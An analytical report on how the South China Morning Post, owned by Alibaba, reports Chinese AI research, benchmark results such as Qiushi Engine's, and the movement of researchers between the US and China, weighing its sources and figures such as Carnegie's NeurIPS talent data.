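# How the South China Morning Post reports Chinese AI research and the movement of researchers

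## The newspaper, its owner and its sources

The South China Morning Post (SCMP) is an English-language daily newspaper in Hong Kong. Tse Tsan-tai, an anti-Qing revolutionary, and Alfred Cunningham, a British journalist, founded it in 1903. Since 2016 it has belonged to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, which also builds the Qwen family of AI models. Many people outside China who do not read Chinese follow the country's AI research through the paper, or through websites that rewrite its stories. How reliable those stories are depends partly on the owner and editors, but in most cases more on the documents and people each story draws on.

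The paper has a small circulation, which averaged 101,652 copies a day in the first half of 2015, a quarter of them digital. It reaches far more people online, with some 35 million readers a month across all its platforms in September 2024. Few of them can be in mainland China, where the authorities block the website. Alibaba removed the paywall in April 2016, saying it wanted to open the paper's China coverage to readers around the world. The paper introduced a metered paywall in August 2020, when advertising was weak. *Chow Chung-yan*, a profile on the company's website, credits the editor-in-chief with opening offices in the United States, Brussels and Nairobi.

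Several of the newspaper's desks cover AI. Technology reporters cover the companies, their models and their chips. Science reporters, who work within the China coverage that Chow has directed since 2007, write about laboratories, published papers and scientists' careers. Military reporters write about weapons, exercises and the institutes of the armed forces. Technology reporters can usually ring a company, its rivals and an analyst, but reporters on military AI seldom have anyone to ring and often start from a research paper or tender posted online.

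### Alibaba's ownership

Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought the paper in 1986 and sold control of it in 1993 to the Malaysian businessman Robert Kuok. On 11 December 2015 Alibaba announced that it would buy the SCMP Group's media business for HK$2 billion (about US$266 million), and the companies completed the sale on 5 April 2016. Alibaba promised to uphold the paper's editorial independence. Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, wrote to readers that "the world needs a plurality of views when it comes to China coverage". He also complained that Western news organisations covered the country "through a very particular lens". This complaint is in tension with the promise of independence, because Tsai was telling the paper's editors something about the coverage he wanted, even if he never gave them instructions.

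Judging by the public dates, Alibaba did not choose Tammy Tam, who edited the paper for its first decade under Alibaba's ownership. The South China Morning Post reported in November 2015 that Tam, then deputy editor, would succeed Wang Xiangwei as editor-in-chief on 1 January 2016. Alibaba announced its purchase about a month later, though China Daily reported within days of the Post's article that the companies were in talks.

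In October 2025 Tsai, chairman of both Alibaba and the newspaper, changed the paper's leadership. Catherine So, the chief executive, left. Tam took the new post of publisher, in charge of both the newsroom and the business (Carmona, 2025, *SCMP names Tammy Tam as publisher in structural revamp*), and Chow was promoted from executive editor to editor-in-chief. The South China Morning Post's staff profile *Tammy Tam* says she became publisher in December. Tsai's reason, according to GXpress' *Alibaba chair Tsai names Tam as SCMP publisher* (2025), was that "alignment of editorial and business strategy would be crucial" to the paper's commercial viability. The change can be read as giving business interests more influence over the newsroom or, since Tam is a longtime journalist, as giving the newsroom control of the business.

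The Post has a clear conflict of interest because it reports on both Qwen, the model developed by its owner, Alibaba, and Qwen's competitors, which include the models of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot and American companies such as OpenAI and Google. Alibaba gains if the Post praises Qwen or neglects a competitor. It also gains, less directly, from any story that makes Chinese AI look strong, since investors and customers judge Alibaba partly as a Chinese AI company. The conflict matters more in some stories than in others. A ranking of AI models that includes Qwen bears directly on Alibaba's business, but a mathematician's move from an American university back to a Chinese one hardly affects it, unless Alibaba is recruiting from the same group of researchers.

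Before Alibaba bought the SCMP, while the company was trying unsuccessfully to list its shares in Hong Kong, the paper ran articles that questioned its business practices and raised the sale of counterfeit goods. The paper also published an interview in which Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, defended Deng Xiaoping's crackdown on the student protests of 1989. The remark soon disappeared from the article. Alibaba said that the paper had quoted Ma improperly and demanded a correction. The editor-in-chief refused, but the paper suspended the reporter, who later resigned. Alibaba could therefore already put pressure on the paper, which was able to resist only partly. Finding out what the purchase changed would require comparing the SCMP's stories about Alibaba before and after 2016 with another outlet's stories about the same events.

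The usual remedy for such a conflict is disclosure. When the paper's technology stories name Alibaba, they commonly identify it as the Post's owner. That is probably enough for a story about Qwen. It is less useful for a story about DeepSeek that never mentions Alibaba, because the disclosure depends on the company being named. Readers of a rewritten version on another website don't see the disclosure if that site has removed it.

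### The dispute over independence

Complaints that the paper goes easy on Beijing predate Alibaba's ownership. In 1995, under Kuok, it dismissed the cartoonist Larry Feign shortly after running several of his strips about harvesting organs from Chinese prisoners. The paper said it was cutting costs. In 2012 Wang Xiangwei overruled staff editors and cut a full story on the death of the dissident Li Wangyang to two paragraphs, which he later admitted was a bad decision. In May 2015 the paper dropped four columnists who had criticised the government. Blaming Alibaba for the paper's caution therefore requires evidence that the paper has become more cautious under its ownership.

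The New York Times reported in 2018 that Alibaba was steering the South China Morning Post towards promoting China's soft power and that senior editors had rewritten several critical stories. The same year, the South China Morning Post published an interview with Gui Minhai, a bookseller whom the Chinese authorities were then holding. Magnus Fiskesjö, a Cornell academic and a friend of Gui, called it part of a staged spectacle and concluded that the paper "can no longer be trusted as an independent news organisation". This serious charge concerns one kind of source, a person who cannot speak freely and whom the state has made available.

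Peter Langan, a former senior editor, said in October 2022 that he had resigned because the paper rejected his three-month investigation into human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The paper answered that the work had failed to meet its "editorial verification process and publishing standards". An outsider would need the draft and the editors' notes on it to judge between the two accounts. The paper has given similar reasons for withdrawing other pieces. In 2017 it withdrew a column by Shirley Yam, which hinted at family ties between an investor and an ally of Xi Jinping, because it contained "multiple unverifiable insinuations". In December 2023 it pulled an opinion article because it could not "independently verify the author's credentials", as Hong Kong Free Press reported. Verification is a good reason to hold a story back, and a better one if editors apply it as strictly to a laboratory's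 claim of a breakthrough as to an account of abuses.

To look beyond single cases, academic researchers have analysed the paper's text in bulk. Felix Wiebrecht, in Global Media and China in 2018, and Mandy Hoi Man Yu and Dezheng Feng, in the Journal of Language and Politics in 2025, found between them that the paper had moved closer to the Chinese government's position and that it portrays China in a positive light. Yu and Feng studied change over twenty years, a period that included Kuok's ownership and many political events in Hong Kong as well as Alibaba's purchase, so the change of owner is only one possible cause. Franki Jenkins, in Transcience in 2021, used a neater design, comparing news about South Africa in the SCMP and in China Daily, a state newspaper, in 2015, before the sale, and in 2018, after it. She concluded that the SCMP's tone and style made it more effective than state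 media at conveying China's soft power. Other scholars, in 2013, 2016 and 2021, found negative or discriminatory language in the paper's coverage of mainland Chinese people, which complicates the view that it is simply a mouthpiece, though a newspaper can defer to a government while condescending to its citizens.

These studies examine how the newspaper portrays China or China's dealings abroad. A reader can reasonably infer something from them about the tone of its AI coverage, but little about whether a given story reports a benchmark score correctly.

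In surveys by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the public rated the paper the most credible paid newspaper in the city in 2016, with a score of 6.54 out of ten, and again in 2019. Hong Kong readers can check the paper's local news against what they see around them, but they cannot do the same with a story about a laboratory in Hefei. The scores are also old. The first survey dates from the year the paper was sold, and both came before the release of ChatGPT and most of the AI coverage relevant to this report.

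Reporters on the military desk may face harsher pressure. Minnie Chan, an award-winning defence reporter at the paper, went to Beijing to cover the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference, on 29–31 October 2023. Four people, including colleagues and friends, told Reuters that they had been unable to reach her since the day after it ended. On 1 December the Committee to Protect Journalists (2023) called on the Chinese authorities to disclose where she was. The SCMP replied that she was on personal leave and that her family had said she was safe, and it threatened legal action. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders said it believed that China was holding her. RTP's *Jornalista desaparecida há três anos estará detida na China diz Repórteres Sem Fronteiras* (2026) reports that the organisation relied on several unnamed sources. The organisation said that the charges were not public but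 appeared to concern national security, and that she could face at least ten years in prison. Because its sources are unnamed, its account could be wrong, but it fits her long silence better than personal leave does. A defence reporter who knows of the case has good reason to prefer published papers to private conversations with officers.

### The raw material of an AI story

Most of the newspaper's AI stories are based on a research paper, an announcement or a broadcast that readers can look up. These sources differ considerably in what they can prove.

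A paper in a scientific journal shows that named people at named institutions claim a result, and that an editor and a few reviewers thought it worth printing. Reviewers rarely repeat the experiments. Some Chinese military universities also publish their own journals, in which author and editor may have the same employer. A preprint, which researchers post online before any review, is weaker evidence than a journal paper in most sciences, but in AI it can be stronger. If the researchers release their code or the model itself, outsiders can test the claim within days. If they release neither, the preprint shows little more than what they claimed and when. Both journal papers and preprints describe what happened in a laboratory or a simulation, and neither is evidence that anybody has put the system to use.

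University announcements are reliable on facts the university controls. If a department's website lists a new professor, the department has very probably hired that person. Announcements are poor evidence of how eminent the new professor is, because the university wants credit for the hire, and they seldom explain why the person left their last job. An interview is often the only source on motives, but scientists who have just moved to a Chinese institute, or just decided to stay in America, may be less candid because their employers can read what they say.

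Chinese state media, such as the news agency Xinhua and the broadcaster CCTV, report what officials want the public to know. That makes them useful sources on government plans, but their reports on the performance of a new drone or chip amount to the maker's claims with official approval. An SCMP story that repeats such a report translates the claims into English without adding evidence for them.

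The SCMP also runs wire copy, subscription stories from agencies such as Reuters and Agence France-Presse, and names the agency in the byline. Alibaba's ownership can affect whether the SCMP picks up such a story and how it trims it, but the agency does the reporting. Other outlets also summarise SCMP stories about Chinese research papers, so five articles may all be based on one reporter's reading of one document, without independently confirming it.

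### Four terms

An institution or author is *PLA-linked* if it belongs to or works with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The term covers both an officer at a military academy and a civilian professor who once wrote a paper with that officer, so it is informative only when the writer specifies the link.

An *open-weight model* is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Examples include Llama, from the American company Meta, and many of Alibaba's Qwen models. The developer generally cannot see what people do with their copies.

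*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as medical records or military manuals. It costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, so a university group can often afford it.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It doesn't require the stronger model's parameters, so it also works on models that a company keeps on its own servers and sells by subscription. US accusations against Alibaba and other Chinese AI firms involve distillation.

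A headline about Chinese researchers "using" an American model could easily confuse fine-tuning with distillation. If a group at a PLA academy fine-tunes Llama on military documents, it has downloaded a public file, perhaps in breach of its licence, and Meta may never have dealt with the group or known about it. To distil a model that an American company keeps on its own servers, the group would have to send it many questions, and the company might have a record of them.

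## Reports on research output: rankings and single results

On 12 June 2026 the SCMP reported that Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, had overtaken Harvard as the world's top academic institution in the Nature Index. This Springer Nature database records who writes the articles in a selected group of journals. Tsinghua University in Beijing came third. According to Huang (2026), in *China’s Zhejiang University tops Harvard*, mainland Chinese institutions took nine of the top ten places and 17 of the top 20, with Stanford 12th and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 17th. The selection of journals makes the ranking good evidence about Chinese science as a whole but poor evidence about Chinese AI.

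### How the Nature Index counts

Springer Nature ranks institutions by a measure called Share, which divides one point per article equally among its authors and credits each author's portion to their employer. A paper with four authors, one of them at Tsinghua, gives Tsinghua 0.25. If that author lists a second employer, Tsinghua gets 0.125. A simpler measure, Count, gives an institution a full point for any article with at least one author who works there.

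Different universities lead on the two measures. In the figures for March 2025 to February 2026 in Jinan University's *暨南大学自然指数分析报告（第5期）* (2026), Zhejiang leads the world's universities on Share, with 1,233.97, but its Count of 3,200 is only the sixth highest on the mainland. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), which belongs to the state body that runs many of the country's research institutes, has the highest mainland Count, 5,077, followed by Peking University with 4,261 and Tsinghua with 3,957. The University of CAS has almost five articles for each point of Share and Zhejiang has 2.6, so Zhejiang depends less on outside partners. Share is the better guide to how much an institution contributed, but it divides the credit for a paper equally among its authors, however much work each did. It also gives every article the same value, so an article in *Nature*, which published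 1,239 in the yearly totals in Nature Index's *Frequently asked questions*, earned the same as one in *Advanced Functional Materials*, which published 4,635.

Huang wrote that the nine Chinese places in the top ten were "up from eight" the year before. But *nine of top 10 global research universities in china* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, had already found nine Chinese universities in the top ten of the 2025 academic table. The Nature Index press release (2026) uses "up from eight" for a different table, which ranks universities together with government institutes, companies and hospitals, and puts CAS first, Zhejiang second and Harvard third. Huang seems to have applied the comparison to the wrong table, though Springer Nature has since recalculated the 2025 tables and the revised academic one may show eight. If this is a mistake, it is a small one, but it makes a lead that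 China already held look new.

Springer Nature also changed its list of journals in the year that Harvard lost first place. After a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, it added 17 applied-science journals, one conference and 15 social-science journals. Chinese institutions hold the top 31 places in applied sciences, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* (2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua. Harvard leads in social sciences, so the additions helped both Zhejiang and Harvard, and the published figures don't show which gained more. The new list may have affected the year in which Zhejiang passed Harvard, but it doesn't account for China's growth. Springer Nature applied it to both 2024 and 2025, and on that basis China's output rose by 22.4 per cent and that of the United States by 4.2 per cent.

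Xinhua presented the ranking in its headline as proof of scientific strength. The SCMP was more restrained, at least on this story. It gave only the ranking in its headline and explained in the line beneath that the list measures output in high-quality publications. Nature Index itself advises against using its metrics alone to judge an institution.

### Where AI papers appear

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and the Nature Index covered none until 2026. Nature Research Intelligence's *Nature Index looks to expand into applied sciences* (2025) proposed adding only one, the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems, and the final list also has room for only one. A robotics paper at that conference very probably counts towards a university's ranking, as does an AI paper in *Nature* or *Nature Communications*, but a paper at NeurIPS, one of the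 leading annual machine-learning conferences, does not. Chemistry matters far more to the rankings. China had 53 per cent of the world's chemistry Share in 2025, against 15 per cent for the United States, so a university with excellent battery chemists and no AI group could rank high.

The full set of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, is a better sample. Tsinghua was the most common author affiliation, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of CAS, according to a Nikkei Asia report in KrASIA, *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Zhejiang, which is first in the Nature Index, is not in the top four. The figures come from *From Beijing to San Francisco*, by Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), who took every accepted paper from OpenReview, the conference's submission website. They counted each distinct affiliation on a paper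 once, including both employers of an author who has two. Their tally is therefore closer to Count than to Share. If one Tsinghua student and nine Google engineers write a paper together, Tsinghua and Google each get one.

Neither count shows which papers are important. Prizes help a little, and they don't suggest that China is ahead only in volume. Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington led the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025.

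Company research is harder to count, because companies choose what to publish. A laboratory that finds a better way to train a model may keep it secret, and the count then misses its best work. This probably affects China and the United States unequally. The Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University examined 118,000 AI papers from the start of 2025 to early 2026. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports their finding that universities and public institutes still form the backbone of AI research in mainland China, although leading companies and new laboratories have concentrated influence there. In the United States, company research reaches more widely across the field. Academics need publications for their careers and engineers at OpenAI mostly don't, so a count of papers probably overstates China's research relative to America's. The same study found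 that mainland research was the most concentrated on fashionable topics and American research was broader, which a total doesn't show either.

Paper counts also cannot show who has the best working systems or how many people use them. The NeurIPS figures are strong evidence that Chinese universities train and employ a great many capable AI researchers. They do not show where those researchers later work, a question the Carnegie Endowment has studied by following NeurIPS authors over several years.

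### Qiushi Engine and Claude Code

A story about a single result at least names a system that someone has tested. One example is Bela's *Chinese AI agent Qiushi Engine outperforms Anthropic's Claude Code in autonomous research*, which the SCMP published on 21 July 2026. Qiushi Engine, developed by a team led by Zhejiang University, is an *agent*, a program that lets a language model plan work, run code and use tools over many steps. It had reached first place on the ResearchClawBench leaderboard, ahead of Open Science Desktop and Claude Code, the coding agent from the American company Anthropic.

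Bela called the ranking international, which describes the entrants better than the organisers. She also reported that a team led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built the benchmark. There is little sign that the organisers favoured Chinese systems. Their own paper, *ResearchClawBench* (2026), ranks Anthropic's products first both among the agents and among the language models tested without a full agent around them.

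The benchmark has 40 tasks in ten sciences, each built from a published paper. The agent receives a question, some related literature and the raw data, but not the paper, and must analyse the data and write a report. In one task, it receives estimates of the mass and spin of two black holes and must work out what they imply about hypothetical ultralight particles. Experts have broken the hidden paper into weighted items, such as summarising the black-hole data correctly (0.20) or deriving the range of particle masses that the data exclude (0.30). A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, marks the report against each item. A score of 50 means the report is as good as the original paper, and a higher score means it is better.

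In the paper, Claude Code averaged 21.5. It did best in physics, with 32.3, and worst in neuroscience, with 5.5. Agents usually finished a report, often a polished one, and most scored above 70 for professionalism. They failed on the science, by choosing the wrong method or baseline, reaching figures that didn't match the evidence, or missing the central mechanism. In a task on quantum circuits, for example, an agent called OpenClaw found the obvious trend, that larger errors build up in deeper circuits, but omitted the original study's error model and most of its checks. It scored 27.45, the highest of any agent on that task.

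Qiushi Engine was the only system on the leaderboard above 30 in July, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Chinese AI*, a summary from a Mexican university. It used GPT-5.5, an American model from OpenAI. The headline's word "agent" is therefore accurate, but the result does not show a Chinese model beating an American one. The Chinese contribution, the system around the model, appears to be substantial. The Shanghai team had also tested GPT-5.5 and 16 other models with only a simple set of tools, and none of them averaged more than 20.7. If the conditions were comparable, the Zhejiang team's design added about ten points or more to GPT-5.5's score.

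The comparison with Claude Code is less controlled, because Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the Shanghai team's paper, so the two agents differed in their language models as well as their design. A fair test of the designs would give both the same model and the same budget. The benchmark's code and data are also public, so later entrants can practise on tasks that the first agents attempted without practice. The marking is a smaller concern. GPT-5.1, which marked the reports, might give higher marks to those from another OpenAI model, but the agents running on GPT-5.4 all scored lower than Claude Code.

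Under the headline, the SCMP added that the engine "can’t reliably make new discoveries yet". This correction is useful but still generous, because the engine scored in the thirties, where 50 is par, and so can't reliably repeat old discoveries either. The Shanghai team cautions that even a score above 50 would not establish a new discovery. Other outlets also put bold headlines above cautious second lines. *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026), a story by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA about a report entitled "The Last AI Built by Humans", has a headline about AI improving "without human intervention". Its summary says only that researchers are exploring how such systems "could eventually refine their own capabilities". People who see a story as a link on a phone may never read the second line.

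### The optics experiments behind the engine

Bela also reported the developers' statement that their engine was capable of "end-to-end autonomous scientific discovery", and rightly attributed it to them. The leaderboard can't support that statement, because ResearchClawBench covers only work on existing data, without a laboratory. The evidence is in a separate paper, *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They connected the engine to a laser, a device that shapes the beam, a diffuser that scrambles it and cameras that record the result, and set it three problems.

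The engine first repeated a published experiment on focusing light through a scrambling material, using different equipment, in 50 steps and about six hours. The most persuasive episode in the paper came after the focusing had worked, when the part of the system that acts as a reviewer judged that the data did not support a further claim about reconstructing images. A follow-up experiment also failed to support the claim, and the engine limited its conclusion accordingly. In the second study, the engine worked out how to test a theory about the coherence of light. As far as the team knew, nobody had tested the theory in optics before, and the measurements agreed with it.

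For the third, the team gave it only a theme, optical computing for AI. Over 206 steps and some 21 hours it made 3,242 calls to its language model and arrived at what Yang and colleagues call a "previously unreported physical mechanism". When two beams A and B overlap, a camera records the brightness

|A|² + |B|² + 2|A||B| cos(θ + φ),

where θ is the phase difference between the beams at that point and φ is an extra shift that the experimenter controls. The last term depends on both inputs together. By measuring at four values of φ, the engine isolated this term and used it to compare pairs of inputs, much as the attention step in a language model compares pairs of words.

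The interference term is textbook optics, and Yang and colleagues cite Hamerly and colleagues' 2019 work on optical neural networks that multiply signals at a light detector. "A new use for a known mechanism" seems more accurate. The tests were also small, with four inputs in one and eight in the other. Still, a program chose the idea, designed the measurements and carried them out on real equipment, which is impressive. The same team has since used the engine to study how to train language models on less data, in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), but a success by an unconnected laboratory would be better evidence than another by the engine's makers.

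### Large multiples and their baselines

Chinese laboratories often announce a result as a multiple, such as "a hundred times faster", which fits in a headline but means little without its baseline. One example is SpikingBrain, a pair of language models from CAS. Its designers took from the brain the idea of neurons that communicate in brief pulses, and replaced much of the usual attention step with one that needs less computation. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), the paper on its successor, reports a speed-up of more than 100 times and a cut in energy use of more than 40 times for the smaller original model.

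The speed-up is a shorter wait for the first word of an answer when the input is four million tokens long. A token is a word or part of one, so such an input is about as long as a shelf of novels. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the input's length, while the computation SpikingBrain's smaller model needs grows in proportion to the length. The advantage therefore grows with the input. If it is 100 times at four million tokens, it should be roughly ten times at 400,000 and very little for a question of ordinary length. The energy figure is "theoretical". It compares the estimated energy use of the model's arithmetic with that of standard 16-bit arithmetic, and was not measured on a running computer.

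The hardware results are less dramatic but more solid. *SpikingBrain* (2025) reports that the smaller model processed text on the C550, a chip from the Chinese company MetaX, at 77 per cent of its speed on Nvidia's A100 with short inputs and 93 per cent with longer ones. A reporter could truthfully write that a Chinese chip had come within seven per cent of the speed of one of Nvidia's, but readers would also need to know that Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, five years before the comparison.

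## Reports on researchers moving between the United States and China

Between 5 June and 15 July 2026 the SCMP published at least five stories about scientists who had left the United States for posts in China or Hong Kong, all by the reporter Shi Huang. Four of the headlines were *Chinese black hole-hunting scientist Dai Liang quits US for Shanghai post*, *Cancer-on-a-chip pioneer Chen Weiqiang returns to China from New York University*, *Noted neurobiologist and ex-taekwondo captain Chih-Ying Su leaves US for China* and *Award-winning chemist Zhang Wei leaves US to join China’s Great Bay University*. In each, a distinction comes before the scientist's name and the departure comes after it. Each story takes two or three minutes to read. None of these four scientists works in AI.

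In the fifth report, *Google DeepMind director Cao Liangliang makes a boomerang return to Hong Kong*, Shi (2026) reported on 8 July that Cao, formerly a principal engineer and director at Google's AI laboratory, had become a chair professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Shi follows his career from a Chinese university to a master's degree in Hong Kong, a doctorate in Illinois, and jobs at IBM, Apple and Google. Readers can check nearly all of this. Shi also quotes Cao's personal website, where he called the return "a full-circle moment for me". Shi's own forecast, a favourable one, is that Cao's influence "could energise Hong Kong's academic ecosystem".

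The new employer and the scientist both want such a story to appear, so confirmation from the old employer is worth more, and the SCMP sometimes gets it. When the nanotechnologist Wang Zhonglin left the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2024, a professor there confirmed his resignation, according to the SCMP story copied in the University of Marburg's *Nanotech pioneer Wang Zhonglin leaves US to work in China ‘full time’* (2024). The words "full time" matter because a scientist can hold posts in both countries at once. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a physicist called Duan who helped set up a quantum centre at Tsinghua in 2010 and became a professor there in 2011, while still working at the University of Michigan. For someone like him, the year of "leaving" depends partly on how the word is defined.

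### The ten scientists of July 2026

Two days after the Cao story, the South China Morning Post collected earlier profiles in *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026). The newspaper said that "dozens" had made such a move that year and that it had chosen ten "whose stories resonated with our readers". Because it chose them for their popularity, the list is not a representative sample of researchers who moved.

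Two of the ten work in AI. Ling Haibin, who helped to create the first plant-identification app for mobile phones, went from Stony Brook University in New York to Westlake University in Hangzhou. Liang Jie, an expert on image and video compression, joined the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo. Omar Yaghi could be counted as a third, though he is a chemist who will use AI to find new materials. He shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry and left Berkeley for Tsinghua to lead what *Nobel-winning US chemist will move to China to lead AI institute* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times, calls an AI institute. The others include a neurobiologist, an energy scientist and two chip specialists.

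Neither AI researcher quite fits the headline, which is about people who left the US and UK "so far in 2026". Ling's website gives 2025 as the year he joined Westlake, and *Top AI researcher Haibin Ling quits US post to join China's Westlake* (Khanh Linh, 2026) reported that the university announced his appointment that December. Liang did move in January 2026, but from Canada. *Leading computer vision researcher Liang Jie leaves Canada for Chinese university* (Ngo, 2026) drew on the SCMP's own story about him, whose headline had called him "North America's" top scientist in his field. These are small slips, and both men did move to China, but a reader who used the list to count AI researchers leaving the US in 2026 would count two instead of none.

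The introduction to the list singles out two reasons for leaving: too little funding and too few chances for Chinese academics to lead projects in the West. The reasons in the entries are more varied. The headline on Zhang Kai's departure from Yale includes the quote "Impossible for Chinese". Jiang Jianfeng, a chip scientist who left MIT for Peking University, called his return a "natural choice". He was supervising doctoral students 18 months after his own doctorate, a step that usually takes eight to ten years. In a separate profile, *AI expert Guo-Jun Qi leaves US for China*, Ling Xin reported that Qi liked the "free-spirited atmosphere" at Westlake.

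All of this is plausible, but it comes from people who have just accepted the job. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) covers the drawbacks of moving. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the magazine that Silicon Valley frequently pays two or three times as much as Chinese technology companies, that Chinese academia has "unpleasant bureaucratic and political constraints", and that some returnees lose their foreign collaborators. Newspapers have no event to report when a researcher weighs those drawbacks and stays in California.

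It is hard to establish how many people return. An Agence France-Presse story carried by Space War notes that no official database exists; the agency's reporters found at least 20 prominent moves in a year by reading announcements. A 2025 CNN tally, republished by Egypt Independent, counted at least 85 scientists who had gone from the United States to Chinese institutions since the start of 2024. Both counts cover only people prominent enough for journalists to notice, and a count from publication records is far larger. *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives 1,409 returnees in chemistry, physics and the life sciences in 2022 alone, up from 31 in 2004. The SCMP's "dozens" is therefore, if anything, much too low for science as a whole, though this doesn't mean that returnees explain China's rise in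 AI.

### Where the authors of NeurIPS papers work

Following a defined group of people, whether or not they moved, gives better evidence. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced NeurIPS 2025 authors from their first degree to their current employer. They found that 41 per cent worked in China, up from 27 per cent in 2022, and 34 per cent worked in the United States, down from 46 per cent.

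By their count, the conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. That is more than the 5,290 papers in the previous section, probably because it includes the conference's smaller tracks. The sample is the 10,280 authors with full career histories, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that researchers enter these histories themselves on OpenReview. People who fill in their profiles completely may differ from people who don't. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, so some of the difference between the two years could come from the change of method.

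An earlier edition covered 2019. The 2019 column below comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), also from Carnegie, and the rest comes from Ma and Yang. "Chinese-trained" describes people whose first degree is from China, which both studies use as a rough indicator of where someone comes from.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
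|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-trained | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| All authors who work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| All authors who work in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |

The entries are approximate. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang give 28 per cent for China and 42 per cent for the United States, which would make the American fall since then eight points instead of twelve. The Economist did its own count for 2025 and found that 51 per cent of authors had started out in China, six points below Carnegie's figure. But every version shows the same trend, and the versions differ by less than the change since 2019.

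Comparing these figures with the SCMP's "dozens" may be misleading. The rise from 27 to 41 per cent is 14 points, or about 1,440 of 10,280 people. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the unrounded shares as 27.1 and 40.6 per cent, which makes the rise 13.5 points, or about 1,390 people. Either total is many times the number of returnees the SCMP mentions, and covers only one field.

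But the figure of 1,390 is the gap between the 4,170 or so authors in the 2025 sample who worked in China and the 2,790 who would have done so at the 2022 share. It is not a count of people who moved, and most of the 1,390 may never have lived anywhere else. The two figures also cover different periods (three years against half a year) and different groups, since the newspaper's "dozens" are established scientists while many NeurIPS authors are students. The comparison does show that a few dozen eminent returnees, most of them in other fields, are too few to make up a shift of this size themselves.

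### Staying and returning

A better test is to calculate from the table what share of all authors are Chinese-trained and work in China. In 2022, 46 per cent of authors were Chinese-trained and 57 per cent of those worked in China, which makes 26.2 per cent of the sample. In 2025 the figures were 57 and 69 per cent, which makes 39.3 per cent. This increase of 13.1 points accounts for nearly all of the 13.5-point rise, so authors trained elsewhere contributed almost nothing to it.

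The 13.1 points divide into two parts:

(change in *o*) × (average *r*) = 0.11 × 0.63 = 6.9 points

(change in *r*) × (average *o*) = 0.12 × 0.515 = 6.2 points

Slightly more than half of the shift happened because more of the field's authors had studied in China, which has nothing to do with anyone's decision to leave the United States. The rest happened because a larger share of Chinese-trained authors worked in China. Returnees could have contributed to this second part, because the 69 per cent includes people who went abroad and came back as well as people who never left.

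Sheehan and Zhuang's data can be used to estimate how much of this increase comes from researchers returning to China. Of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, 100 were Chinese-trained and working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. At that rate, about five per cent would return in three years. In 2022, 43 of every 100 Chinese-trained authors worked outside China, so about two of them would have returned by 2025. That would have raised the share working in China from 57 to 59 per cent, but it rose to 69 per cent.

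The whole rise would require about 28 per cent of the Chinese-trained authors abroad to have gone back to China within three years, more than five times the pace in the sample. With a sample of only 100, the true six-year rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 per cent, but even 17 per cent would account for less than a third of the rise. Sheehan and Zhuang also classed people by where their institution is headquartered, so a researcher who moved to an American company's Beijing laboratory would still count as having stayed.

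A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that 30 per cent of the AI researchers around them go back to China. If that were typical and recent, return would matter much more than the estimate above allows. However, the figure is one student's impression of one circle. The 2019 group, for its part, may have settled in America before Chinese laboratories became attractive. Counting how many authors now working in China took a degree or held a job abroad after their first degree would settle the question, and Ma and Yang's career histories contain that information. Without that count, the most likely reading is that staying explains considerably more of the shift than returning, and that the growing number of Chinese graduates in the field explains more than either.

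These figures complicate stories about researchers leaving the United States. Chinese-trained authors working outside China made up about 20 per cent of the conference sample in 2022 and 18 per cent in 2025, but because the conference grew, their absolute number has probably risen. Ma and Yang found that the Chinese-trained share of the American AI workforce had risen by four percentage points in three years. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were born in China.

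### Visa rules and other reasons to stay

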